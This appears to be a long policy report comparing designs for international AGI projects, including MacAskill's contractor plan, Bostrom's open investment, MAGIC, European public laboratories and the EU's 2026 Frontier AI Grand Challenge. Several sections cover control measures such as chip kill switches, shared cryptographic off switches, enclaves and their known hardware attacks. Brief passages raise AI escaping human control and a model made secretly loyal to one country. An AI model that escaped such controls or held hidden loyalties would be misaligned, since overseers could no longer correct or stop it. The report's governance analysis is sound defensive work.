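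It would do less to stop a government that controlled the building. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks on enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both of which use a device fitted between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces them to a weakness in how processors encrypt memory, because the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted, which helps an attacker work out secrets. Fixing this requires new hardware. The attacks require physical access, so a well-guarded data centre is fairly safe from them, but a government that controlled the guards could carry them out.

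Gekker and colleagues say that current enclaves were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. They propose a sealed module that would hold the weights and do little except run the model, but they think it is probably several years away. Someone would also have to control the module's cryptographic keys. The chipmaker usually controls the keys for today's enclaves, and Nvidia is an American company. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how countries could come to trust a chip, for example by developing a new design together.

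Ansari rated 20 hardware controls in April 2026. The ones that would help the founders most are the least developed.

| Control | What it would do for the founders | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at the site | Check the machines and who runs them | Usable now |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Show whether someone has moved the chips | Near-term |
| Enclaves strong enough for a treaty | Prove what the chips are running | Needs research |
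| Off switches inside chips | Stop a seized site | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training | Keep one government from starting a run alone | Speculative |

Nvidia's encrypted links between chips remove one of Ansari's objections to enclaves, but physical access remains a problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in very few places, and warns that protecting them from the most capable states could take many years. The American think tank IFP wants government agencies to agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility. Founders could ask for similar guidelines and tests before they pay for a large training run.

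### Ownership, loyalty and the safety policy

Under the draft treaty, the body would own the intellectual property in everything the project produced, including the models. Ownership is a stronger right than Intelsat's right to use its contractors' inventions. But unlike the 1964 Intelsat agreement, the draft does not cover intellectual property the company already owned. A developer would bring its own private code and training methods, and another firm might be unable to continue the work without them. An AGI contract should include a licence to use them, agreed before work starts.

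The company could also benefit from a model it didn't own by training another model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. Gekker and colleagues note that even very secure hardware would not prevent this, because the answers have to leave the machine. The contract would have to forbid distillation, and auditors would need access to the company's other projects to check for it.

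Members would also limit what the project could write in the model's constitution, the document that describes how it should behave. The model must not be loyal to any single country or person. Forethought thinks a private company's AGI would by default follow its chief executive or the company's governance, and an international project's AGI would follow its governing board. A model loyal to the board would not be neutral if one member controlled most of the board's decisions.

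The draft treats these limits as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. It does not list the rest of the constitution or the interpretation of unclear passages as major decisions, so the United States could apparently settle both alone with its ordinary majority. A rule against loyalty to one country would be much stronger if any interpretation of it also needed two thirds of the votes.

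The members would also have to agree by a two-thirds majority on a "responsible scaling policy", which would require stricter safeguards as models became more capable. The draft has no provision for what the project should do if they can't agree. It should forbid large training runs until a policy is in force, since otherwise a member that disliked every proposed policy could prolong the talks while the work continued.

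### Training outside the project

Member countries would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute of the largest known run, unless the body approved. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model would not gain a meaningful ability to automate AI research. The body could change the limit later.

In a large training run, each H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could reach the limit in about 17 days, while a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about that size, but may miss smaller ones. The limit therefore looks enforceable for now. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to 10²⁶ FLOP, the hidden site could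 train one in under ten months, or in about a month at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computers to fail before other controls do. They report that Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, has located those housing just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Companies can also stay under the limit by improving a finished model in small steps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test checks that a treaty would later need, such as video inspections of data centres.

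A more immediate weakness is that the draft's list of major decisions omits approval of outside training runs, so the United States could use its ordinary majority to approve runs by American companies. The list does include enforcement, so the other members could not act against those companies without American votes.

### Limits on automated AI research

Forethought would focus the restrictions on AI that can do all the work of improving AI, because progress could then become extremely fast. People would have little time to fix safety problems, and a small lead over rivals could become overwhelming. AI that screens for cancer or forecasts political events does not create this danger in the same way.

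Governments could require permission for every training run above the limit, and grant it to trusted companies that accept oversight. Or they could let companies train without permission, but make it a crime to produce a large model that meaningfully improves automated AI research. MacAskill considers the first option more restrictive and the second riskier. Requiring permission seems better at the start, because a government can refuse a run before the model exists.

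He thinks enforcement is realistic because few companies can afford such large training runs. The project could test their models at intervals during training and place supervisors inside the companies. Penalties could include a ban on further training or even prison. He expects companies to have little reason to cheat, because they could still make large profits from permitted AI. He compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work even though nobody can define every kind of fraud in advance.

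The comparison is only partly convincing. Fraud usually has victims who complain, whereas a company that secretly used AI to speed up its research might harm nobody until much later. The incentives may also be stronger than MacAskill expects, as Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers will have extremely strong reasons to use automated researchers to improve their own models. A ban on the ability itself would also have to allow AI to do ordinary programming. By early 2026 AI was generating about half of Google's new code, according to Gekker and colleagues.

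Limiting how developers use the ability might be easier. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard cap on how much AI may speed up a project's research, since work that goes 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of human review. An international body could put such a cap in its own contract, but it would find it much harder to check compliance at companies outside the project.

### Auditors and checkpoints

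The founders need to know when to use their powers, and the contractor's engineers will usually see a danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse describes internal controls for an AGI project run by the American government, many of which would suit an international project.

An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules were effective. It would be modeled on the inspector general of an American agency, who can demand the agency's records and subpoena other information. An international body has no such powers of its own, so the contract would have to give its auditors access to records, staff and machines. The treaty should also oblige host states to enforce that access.

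A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage but would not choose the safety measures, because people who must decide whether to go ahead may let their hopes affect the estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that no established method exists for making these estimates. They would still be useful if the founders, rather than the contractor, employed the team, because the founders could then compare the company's estimate with a second opinion.

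Work would stop at set checkpoints, such as before training, before staff start using the model for research, and before the model gets access to more computer systems. The technical staff would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to agree. Under MacAskill's voting rules the United States can continue most work on its own, but at a checkpoint the work stays stopped until enough others consent. Governments would presumably choose the experts, so the board might not be very independent.

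Any technical employee could also halt a training run immediately, as workers can on a Toyota production line. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the harm a saboteur could do.

One of these controls conflicts with MacAskill's plan. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks to prevent theft, and notes that this rules out a remote off switch. A named person inside the project would instead carry out an order to stop. Chips with expiring licences might avoid the conflict, because a courier could bring each new licence to the site.

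Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a programme to develop ways to verify AI treaties. It would sit outside the most secret part of the project so that foreign scientists could work on it. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions. China could join this work long before it was ready to join the project.

### If the company's staff leave

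If 50 of the contractor's best researchers resigned and started a company, they would still remember how they trained the model, even though secure enclaves would make it hard for them to take the weights and the body would own any patents.

Researchers would need approval for a large training run inside the member countries, so they could not easily repeat the work there. They could repeat it in a country outside the agreement if it had enough chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of about 1.1 million frontier chips in Chinese hands. If each were equivalent to one H100, the chips could together perform 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a month. Few American researchers would move to China, but even a small number might be able to repeat the work.

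The body could prepare for the company leaving by requiring it to keep full written records and by paying a second developer to follow the work. The contract could also let the body hire the company's staff directly if that happened. At Hanford in 1946, much of the workforce stayed when General Electric replaced DuPont. These measures protect the project if the company leaves, but they can't make researchers stay.

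### If the company refuses an instruction

An order to stop is the easiest to enforce. If the body owns the data centre and employs its operators, they can cut the power. If it rents the building, the lease needs to give it the right to cut the power, and the person who carries out the order should not be employed by the contractor.

An order to do something, such as repair a fault or explain a training method, is much harder to enforce. Kill switches and divided keys can't make engineers work. If the company refused, the body would have to bring in another firm under a step-in right, and that firm would need up-to-date copies of the weights and code. The contract could require the company to deposit new code every day on machines that the body controls. The company may also comply slowly without openly refusing, and auditors would be most useful in that case.

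Sometimes the staff would be right to refuse an order. If an American official told them to make the model secretly loyal to the United States, the other founders would want them to say no. The contract should protect employees who refuse such an order and let them report it to every founder at once.

### If the host state seizes the site

Forethought points out that a government can take control of a company by force, but force may not be necessary. The American government could order the contractor not to send weights abroad, or to give American officials priority in using the model. The restrictions on Anthropic's model in June 2026 show how quickly such an order can take effect. The allies would hardly use a kill switch to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips over an export rule that might last a few weeks. The United States could therefore gain control in small steps, none serious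 enough to provoke that response.

If the United States sent soldiers, it would get half the computers and most of the staff. If the model were running at the time, it would probably get the weights too, because current secure hardware is unlikely to protect them. If the allies used the kill switches to shut everything down first, the United States would lose the model, but this might delay it by only a few months, because it would still have the researchers and could train another model on American companies' computers.

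Copies of the model abroad would protect the other founders better. If they held the encrypted weights and enough shares of the key to decrypt them, they could run the same model on their half of the computers. The United States would then gain much less from a seizure, because it would not be the only country with AGI. The other founders would need their own operators and engineers, and they would have to receive each new version as the contractor trained it.

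This arrangement works only if the allies can unlock the model without the United States. The United States has good reason to refuse that, because six allies with the key could take the model for themselves as easily as protect it. But if unlocking requires American consent, the United States can seize its half and leave the allies with files they can't open. Secret sharing lets the founders choose which of these risks to accept, but it cannot remove both.

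## Two designs with no chosen contractor: open investment and a public laboratory

Under MacAskill's plan, governments choose a laboratory, pay it and then have to control it. Two other designs try to avoid choosing a contractor. In one, companies keep building AGI with private money, which can come from investors in any country. In the other, governments set up a public laboratory and build AGI themselves.

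### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that AGI companies sell shares to people and governments worldwide, while the government of their home country sets the safety rules. He thinks this is already fairly close to the present situation. Alphabet and Meta trade on the stock market, and by October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Much of his advice is therefore about what governments should not do, above all nationalise the companies.

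In the version with several companies, little would change except that more foreigners would hold shares and governments would promise not to seize the firms. In the version with one company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, the American government would help the company get well ahead. The government could subsidise it, limit rivals' access to advanced chips, and choose not to enforce competition law when it buys those rivals.

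Bostrom does not choose between the versions. Competition should bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is an ordinary technology, but if AGI could escape human control, a company with no close rivals is safer because it has time to stop and test.

The version with one company still involves choosing a developer. Bostrom suggests that the United States could require a licence for AGI projects and issue only one. That licence would probably be worth far more than the contract in MacAskill's plan, but Bostrom does not say how officials should decide who gets it.

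### What a foreign shareholder gets

Bostrom would let any one country own perhaps 20% of AGI Corp. The country's influence would depend on which class of shares it held. In his example, class A, B and C shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes respectively, and all earn part of the profits.

Suppose the company issues 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C (these quantities are invented), and every share earns the same profit. The shares carry 11,800 votes in total. A government with 200 class A shares gets 20% of the profits and 1.7% of the votes. Whoever holds the ten class C shares gets 1% of the profits and 85% of the votes.

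Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread, and his numbers are only illustrative. But he also suggests that founders might hold class C shares, and that only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be allowed to buy classes B and C. The United States could offer class C shares to governments that help it keep chips from rivals. A country that refused could still invest but would have almost no say.

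A foreign government would have some influence over AGI Corp even if it owned no shares. It could ban the company's products domestically until the company obeyed local law. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit, the government could sue it in an American court for neglecting that purpose. As a last resort, the government could seize any data centres the company had in that country.

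Bostrom also describes a shared off switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the computers. This seems safer than giving each leader a kill switch that could stop the whole project, though it still needs hardware that soldiers in the building can't bypass.

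None of this guarantees access to the model. When the American government restricted exports in June 2026, a foreign shareholder in Anthropic could have kept every share and still lost access to Fable.

### Bostrom's case against state projects

A Manhattan Project for AGI, run by the American government, would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Bostrom compares this design with open investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

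That is a small difference, and the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, so most people would own next to nothing under either design. Bostrom accepts this but replies that pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of poorer people, that governments would tax some of the profits, and that the realistic alternatives are worse. MacAskill's plan might be better in this respect, since it would give free shares to countries that could not afford any.

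A "CERN for AGI" run jointly by many states would be fairer than a national project, and Bostrom thinks great powers might find it easier to accept. His main worry is security, because staff from all over the world, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would have access to secrets of a kind that particle physicists never had to guard. The laboratory would also need a lot of public money and might be too slow to keep up with companies.

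Intelsat is closest to Bostrom's own model, because its members invested money and expected a return. The main difference is that private investors could own AGI Corp. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful Americans with shares in the company would oppose any attempt to seize it. Mining and oil firms do something similar in countries with unreliable courts, where they take on prominent local families as partners. Private investment would also save governments money. Bostrom expects AI companies to prefer running their own projects to doing contract work.

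He concedes that an Intelsat for AGI might have two advantages. People might see a body set up by governments as more legitimate than a foreign company. Other countries might also keep more of the profits, because the United States would normally tax an American company before its foreign shareholders got anything.

### Objections to open investment

China and other rivals might build their own AGI no matter how many shares they held, because the United States could still keep the best models for its armed forces. Bostrom agrees that shareholding would not stop them at present, and claims only that it would give them less reason to race than a national project would. That is plausible, but ending the race would still require a separate agreement.

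Investors also have reason to doubt that the American government would keep its promises to them. Bostrom points out that the government can already make defence companies fill its orders first, and can block foreign investors or limit their votes. An AGI company would be a more tempting target than an aircraft maker, because it could earn enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. He suggests protecting investors with treaties, overseas holding companies and data centres in several countries. These measures would make seizure harder, but the government could still tell the company what to do without taking its shares.

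Very fast progress would also be a problem, because new regulations take too long to write. Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. But closer government supervision would make the company less independent, and foreign investors are supposed to rely on that independence.

Open investment would also reward the founders and early investors, who already own much of the companies. Some people think these owners have made the world more dangerous and should not profit from it. Governments could tax the owners' gains heavily, but Bostrom wants governments to promise that taxes will not become confiscatory.

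### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose taking frontier development away from companies. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to build advanced AI, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have been for atomic weapons research. They argue that a model could become dangerous during training, so testing it afterwards might be too late.

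Member states would ban all other training runs above a certain amount of compute and make cloud companies enforce the limit. To keep the ban working, they would also track advanced chips and deny them to countries that stayed out. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest known run has since used about 500 times as much, and MacAskill's limit is 1,000 times theirs. A thousand H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Inspectors would therefore have to find data centres far smaller than those they can reliably see from space. Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower the limit over time, which would make the search even harder.

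MAGIC's staff would first try to build a model that they could prove safe and that was about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They would build more capable models only if they succeeded. A public laboratory could follow this rule more easily than a contractor, because it would have no customers waiting and no bonus for finishing early. But nobody knows whether such proofs are possible, so the laboratory might spend years without producing anything more capable than companies already sell.

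Hausenloy and colleagues expect leading researchers to join MAGIC because they could do this work nowhere else. MAGIC would select them for expertise and check their backgrounds and conflicts of interest, while trying to represent many countries. They would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would also promise not to do similar work after leaving, which would help prevent them from using the methods they remember elsewhere, if courts in other countries enforced the promise.

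The site would be in a neutral country, possibly Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which could try more approaches but would be harder to guard. They do not say where the computers would come from or how members would vote, and they leave political feasibility aside.

Governments have since asked for much less. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier AI and help verify them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Such an institution would be closer to the inspectorate in Altman's three outcomes than to a joint laboratory.

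### From a CERN for AI to a middle-power laboratory

European plans for a public laboratory leave out the worldwide ban. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* proposes a laboratory with less commercial pressure to release models, so its researchers could try methods that companies neglect. If it succeeded, the laboratory would create companies, or "incubated champions," and hand them on once private capital could take over.

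Abecassis and colleagues propose a lasting partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI resources but not enough to reach the frontier alone. Researchers would work at a few core sites, many after returning from jobs abroad. The partnership would train the general model, and companies in member countries would adapt it and build products. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members would license the model, but the founders could also publish it or run it centrally.

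The partnership would first use public supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter with its 24,000 GPUs, and then large data centres that the European Union calls gigafactories. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027, but the European Commission did not invite bids until 30 July 2026, when it sought bids for seven (Shelton 2026, *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission expects to name the winners in early 2027 and that sites should open within 18 months of signing contracts. Some may therefore not open until the second half of 2028. The partnership could rent American computers in the meantime, though Abecassis and colleagues want to keep this to a minimum.

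Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes a far more expensive project in *The Moonshot* (2026), which he wrote after the American government restricted Fable. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start the project, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Member governments would own the laboratory, but its leaders would run it like a private company, and a separate group of officials would handle relations with each government. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

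| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computers to use while the data centres are under construction | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht warns that his compute figures might be off by a lot. Even so, his total is less than the capital spending of five American companies in 2026 alone, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects to exceed $700 billion. Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers can match that spending, and recommends that they concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost.

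Leicht's laboratory would have about 3,000 technical staff, with some 150 senior researchers and seven founders above them. It would recruit mainly from American laboratories, partly because the recruits would know how those laboratories work. It would also buy companies such as Mistral for their teams and data, but would not keep their management structures. Leicht thinks these companies have fallen too far behind to lead the project or attract the best researchers.

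The project would still depend on American suppliers for Nvidia's chips and, at first, for AI agents to write much of its code. If Washington blocked the chips, members would withhold chipmaking machines and materials in return. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that the United States might retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence, and that probably no treasury would happily pay its share. He also expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost.

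Leicht himself thinks the project is unlikely to happen. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that the same countries first use their control over parts of the chip supply chain to bargain for access to American models. This order seems sensible, because bargaining needs the same alliance but far less money. However, the access would last only as long as the threat to restrict supply remained believable.

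Leicht also disagrees with Abecassis and colleagues about how much compute a laboratory needs. Abecassis and colleagues want to bet partly on new methods, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht replies that the low costs quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments behind it. He also thinks a company with more chips would probably find a better method first. His argument is convincing for a laboratory that has to reach the frontier within a few years, but less so for one that mainly does research.

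### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, seven European governments and the European Commission launched a research laboratory of this second kind. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts the first phase of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, and the American chipmaker AMD. The countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers.

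That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. If each GPU matched an H100 and the laboratory spent a year's allowance on one model, the training run would use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of what Grok 4 used. EFAI therefore can't compete at the frontier by the usual method. It intends to work on other problems, such as models that predict how physical scenes change.

According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of the participating states will own the non-profit laboratory, and other states can join. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

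At the same Paris summit, the European companies Mistral and ASML announced plans to develop computing capacity together, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports.

### One project or several

MAGIC and AGI Corp both assume that one project would be better than several. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined a similar question for Forethought in 2024, but they considered only a merger of Western projects that would not include China.

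A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition, because rivals watch for each other's mistakes and have a reason to publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation might reduce the harmful competition without losing these benefits.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the West combined its computers, it might get further ahead and have more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than the West. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to tell voters that the project should slow down.

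Davidson and Hadshar think a single project's stronger security would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Even that advantage could disappear if the project had more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

Their main objection is that a single project would have too much power. It would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might get worse AI. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. Rules could require the project to share its models, but it might be powerful enough to ignore those rules. Competing companies have more reason to keep serving their customers, because they would otherwise lose them to rivals.

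Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought conclude that centralising AGI development in one project is "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain. They put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept most of their argument and still prefer one project.

If the United States and China both joined MAGIC and the ban held, they would no longer be racing each other to build AGI. But no competent rival would remain to expose abuses, so the members' votes would have to provide the protection that competition provides now. The proposal's lack of voting rules is therefore a serious gap.

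A middle-power laboratory, by contrast, would add a competitor, which slightly raises the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Leicht's project might still be worth that risk to countries that fear losing access to AI. EFAI should add little to the race while it stays far from the frontier.

Forethought argues that the number of projects depends on income as well as cost, in reply to people who think the rising cost of training makes a single project inevitable. If a frontier model costs $50 billion to train and the market is worth $120 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. If the market is worth only $80 billion, only one company can profit. Governments could also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best model.

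### Licences, jobs and buyouts

When several companies are open to investors, the home government has to decide which of them get a licence and when to withdraw it. Withdrawing a licence would hurt the foreign shareholders the government had promised to protect, so it should publish the grounds for withdrawal before they invest. The rule on selling older weights could be a condition of every licence.

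If AGI Corp is to be the only company building AGI, it could buy out the owners of the others with its own shares instead of cash. Former rivals would then profit from its success, which in the race model gives them less reason to cut corners while the merger is under way. It would be hard to agree on how many shares each company deserves, because nobody knows which would have built AGI first.

MAGIC would take away every frontier developer's right to train larger models, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not mention compensation. Belfield says nationalisation could cost trillions of dollars, and buying the companies here could cost as much. A cheaper settlement would be to hire the companies' researchers individually and let the companies keep selling their existing models. MAGIC would still need computers, and if it rented them from Microsoft or Amazon, that company would be its contractor.

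Leicht's project would buy some companies and hire staff away from others, while Abecassis and colleagues would leave companies independent and license the model to them. EFAI will hire its own researchers. Libnanews reports that its founders want both open science and new European companies, but have not yet set the licences for its results and models. If the laboratory publishes everything, American developers can use it too. If it gives start-ups exclusive rights, other European firms will have to pay for work that public computers made possible. The founders should settle the licences before the laboratory opens, because companies will bargain harder once there is a valuable result to license.

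## The European Union's choice of a developer in 2026

Less than six months before it helped launch EFAI, the European Commission chose a company to train a large open AI model on public supercomputers. The model was meant to cover all 24 official EU languages. The Commission ran the contest, called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, with the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers. The project did not aim for AGI, but it required a group of governments to pick one private developer and lend it their machines, as an AGI project might.

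### The rules

The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) opened the contest on 13 February and offered a single prize of up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) lists the main conditions. Applicants had to be companies established in the EU and under EU control. Universities could join a bid, but a private company had to lead it. Bidders also needed expertise in all the official EU languages and a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters (weights).

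The new model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and comply with the EU's AI Act, and the winner had to publish the model's weights and architecture. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* invited small technology firms to apply, but few of them are likely to have already developed a model of 100 billion parameters.

These announcements contain no safety or security terms beyond compliance with the AI Act. They don't name the judges or give the weight of each criterion, and CINECA refers bidders to a separate guide for applicants. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project with seven partners, organised the contest. CINECA's *AI-BOOST kicked off to establish a prominent open challenge prize programme* lists universities, a computing centre and an online platform for start-ups among the partners. None of the partners trains frontier models,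 so the choice of judges mattered a lot.

Bids were due on 13 April (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The organisers planned to announce the result in May but did so on 19 June, about nine weeks after the deadline. That is still quick for European computing grants. Martins (2025) complained in *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*, slides for a EuroHPC meeting that year, that waiting six months for a grant "kills EU's competitiveness".

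### Why Domyn won

The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, a Milan company that sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. Domyn's partners are two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Domyn had the required record. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two earlier Domyn models, with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters.

The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) says the Commission chose EUROPA to strengthen Europe's capacity to develop advanced AI on its own infrastructure, but any eligible bid would have done that. The announcement doesn't compare EUROPA with other bids or say how many there were, so outsiders can't judge whether the best one won. An international body that chose an AGI developer with so little explanation would have trouble justifying the choice to members whose companies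 had lost.

Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* asks why the Commission did not choose the much better-known Mistral. It points to Domyn's partnership with Fraunhofer, its cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and its practice of installing models on customers' own machines, which keeps the data out of foreign clouds. These are an outsider's guesses, and Mistral may not have applied.

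The rule on EU control is hard to check. Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект* reports that Domyn's backers include G42, from Abu Dhabi, and the American bank BNY, and that the company did not disclose details of its funding. Domyn (2026) also says it is building a supercomputer in partnership with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. A foreign investor can hold shares without controlling a company, so these ties don't show that Domyn broke the rule. But the Commission could have published how it checked who controls the company.

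Control of a developer can also change after it wins an award. *Sovereign Compute*, in the newsletter aicentral, notes that the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, one of Germany's best-known AI developers, in April 2026, the month bids were due. The announced terms give the funder no say over a later sale, as with the seabed contractors.

### What the prize can train

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives top speeds for three EuroHPC machines in the type of arithmetic that AI training uses. JUPITER in Germany can do 23,300 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, LUMI in Finland 4,562 × 10¹⁵ and Leonardo in Italy 4,313 × 10¹⁵. Together that is about 3.2 × 10¹⁹. The winner's share is

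0.025 × 3.2 × 10¹⁹ = 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

A large training run might reach 40% of the top speed, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the prize comes to

8 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

This is equivalent to about 800 H100 chips running for a year, or 7 million chip-hours. Grok 4 took about fifty times as much. OpenAI's machines at the end of 2025 could have done the same work in about four hours.

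The estimate is rough because it covers only three of the twelve supercomputers EuroHPC has bought. Even if the others doubled the total, the prize would provide only a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Portugal's science agency, FCT, was therefore wrong to say in *European Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that the prize guarantees conditions comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models. A better comparison is Apertus, the Swiss public model. Its largest version took over 6 million GPU-hours to train, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

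According to Money.bg, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, has argued that training a top model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of users. That may be true, but the figure for Grok 4 covers only training.

Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text. EUROPA plans a model with about 500 billion parameters. If it used all of them for every token, 10²⁵ FLOP would cover only 3.3 trillion tokens, a quarter of what Domyn used for a much smaller model in 2026. The rules therefore encouraged a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. If EUROPA's model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the same compute would cover 33 trillion tokens.

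But this also makes the 400-billion-parameter minimum a poor measure of quality, because a developer can meet it by adding parameters that the model seldom uses. The Commission also asked for a model that beats the best existing systems on "a range of relevant tasks". This is closer to what the Commission wants, though much depends on who picks the tasks.

Domyn's own chips could give the project more computing power than the prize does. Assuming, cautiously, that each Blackwell chip is equivalent to two H100s, the full cluster would have about 14 times the computing power that EuroHPC is lending. Clubic describes the cluster as available to the project, but Domyn's June announcement says its supercomputer is still under construction. If Domyn does most of the training there, the EU will have chosen the developer but supplied only a small part of the compute.

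### Payment, control and ownership

EuroHPC gives Domyn computing time, and the announcements mention no cash. This partly protects EuroHPC, because Domyn can't keep savings on compute as profit. But Domyn has to find the money for staff and data elsewhere, and it gets no separate reward for safety work. Domyn mostly gains experience. Sharka said that the expertise and infrastructure needed to build the model were even more important than the model itself.

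EuroHPC could withdraw access to its own machines, but this would not stop work on Domyn's cluster. The AI Act may give the Commission more control. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The prize alone would put EUROPA's model almost exactly at that threshold, and additional training on Domyn's own chips could easily push it over.

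After release, nobody can recall the weights. This is part of the appeal for European governments, because no foreign government could cut off their access, as the United States did with Fable in June. Clubic presents EUROPA as a response to such restrictions, though the contest opened four months before the Fable restriction. Applying the same release term to AGI would be reckless unless the developer had first shown that the model was safe no matter who had it.

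### Four winners in 2024

The EU's previous contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, spread its prizes more widely, giving four winners €250,000 each and 2 million GPU-hours each on LUMI or Leonardo. AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge* shows that only small firms applying alone were eligible, which excluded universities, large companies and consortia. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* reports 94 completed applications.

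Each winner had 12 months to develop a model with at least 30 billion parameters. It then had to release the model for non-commercial use or publish its research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

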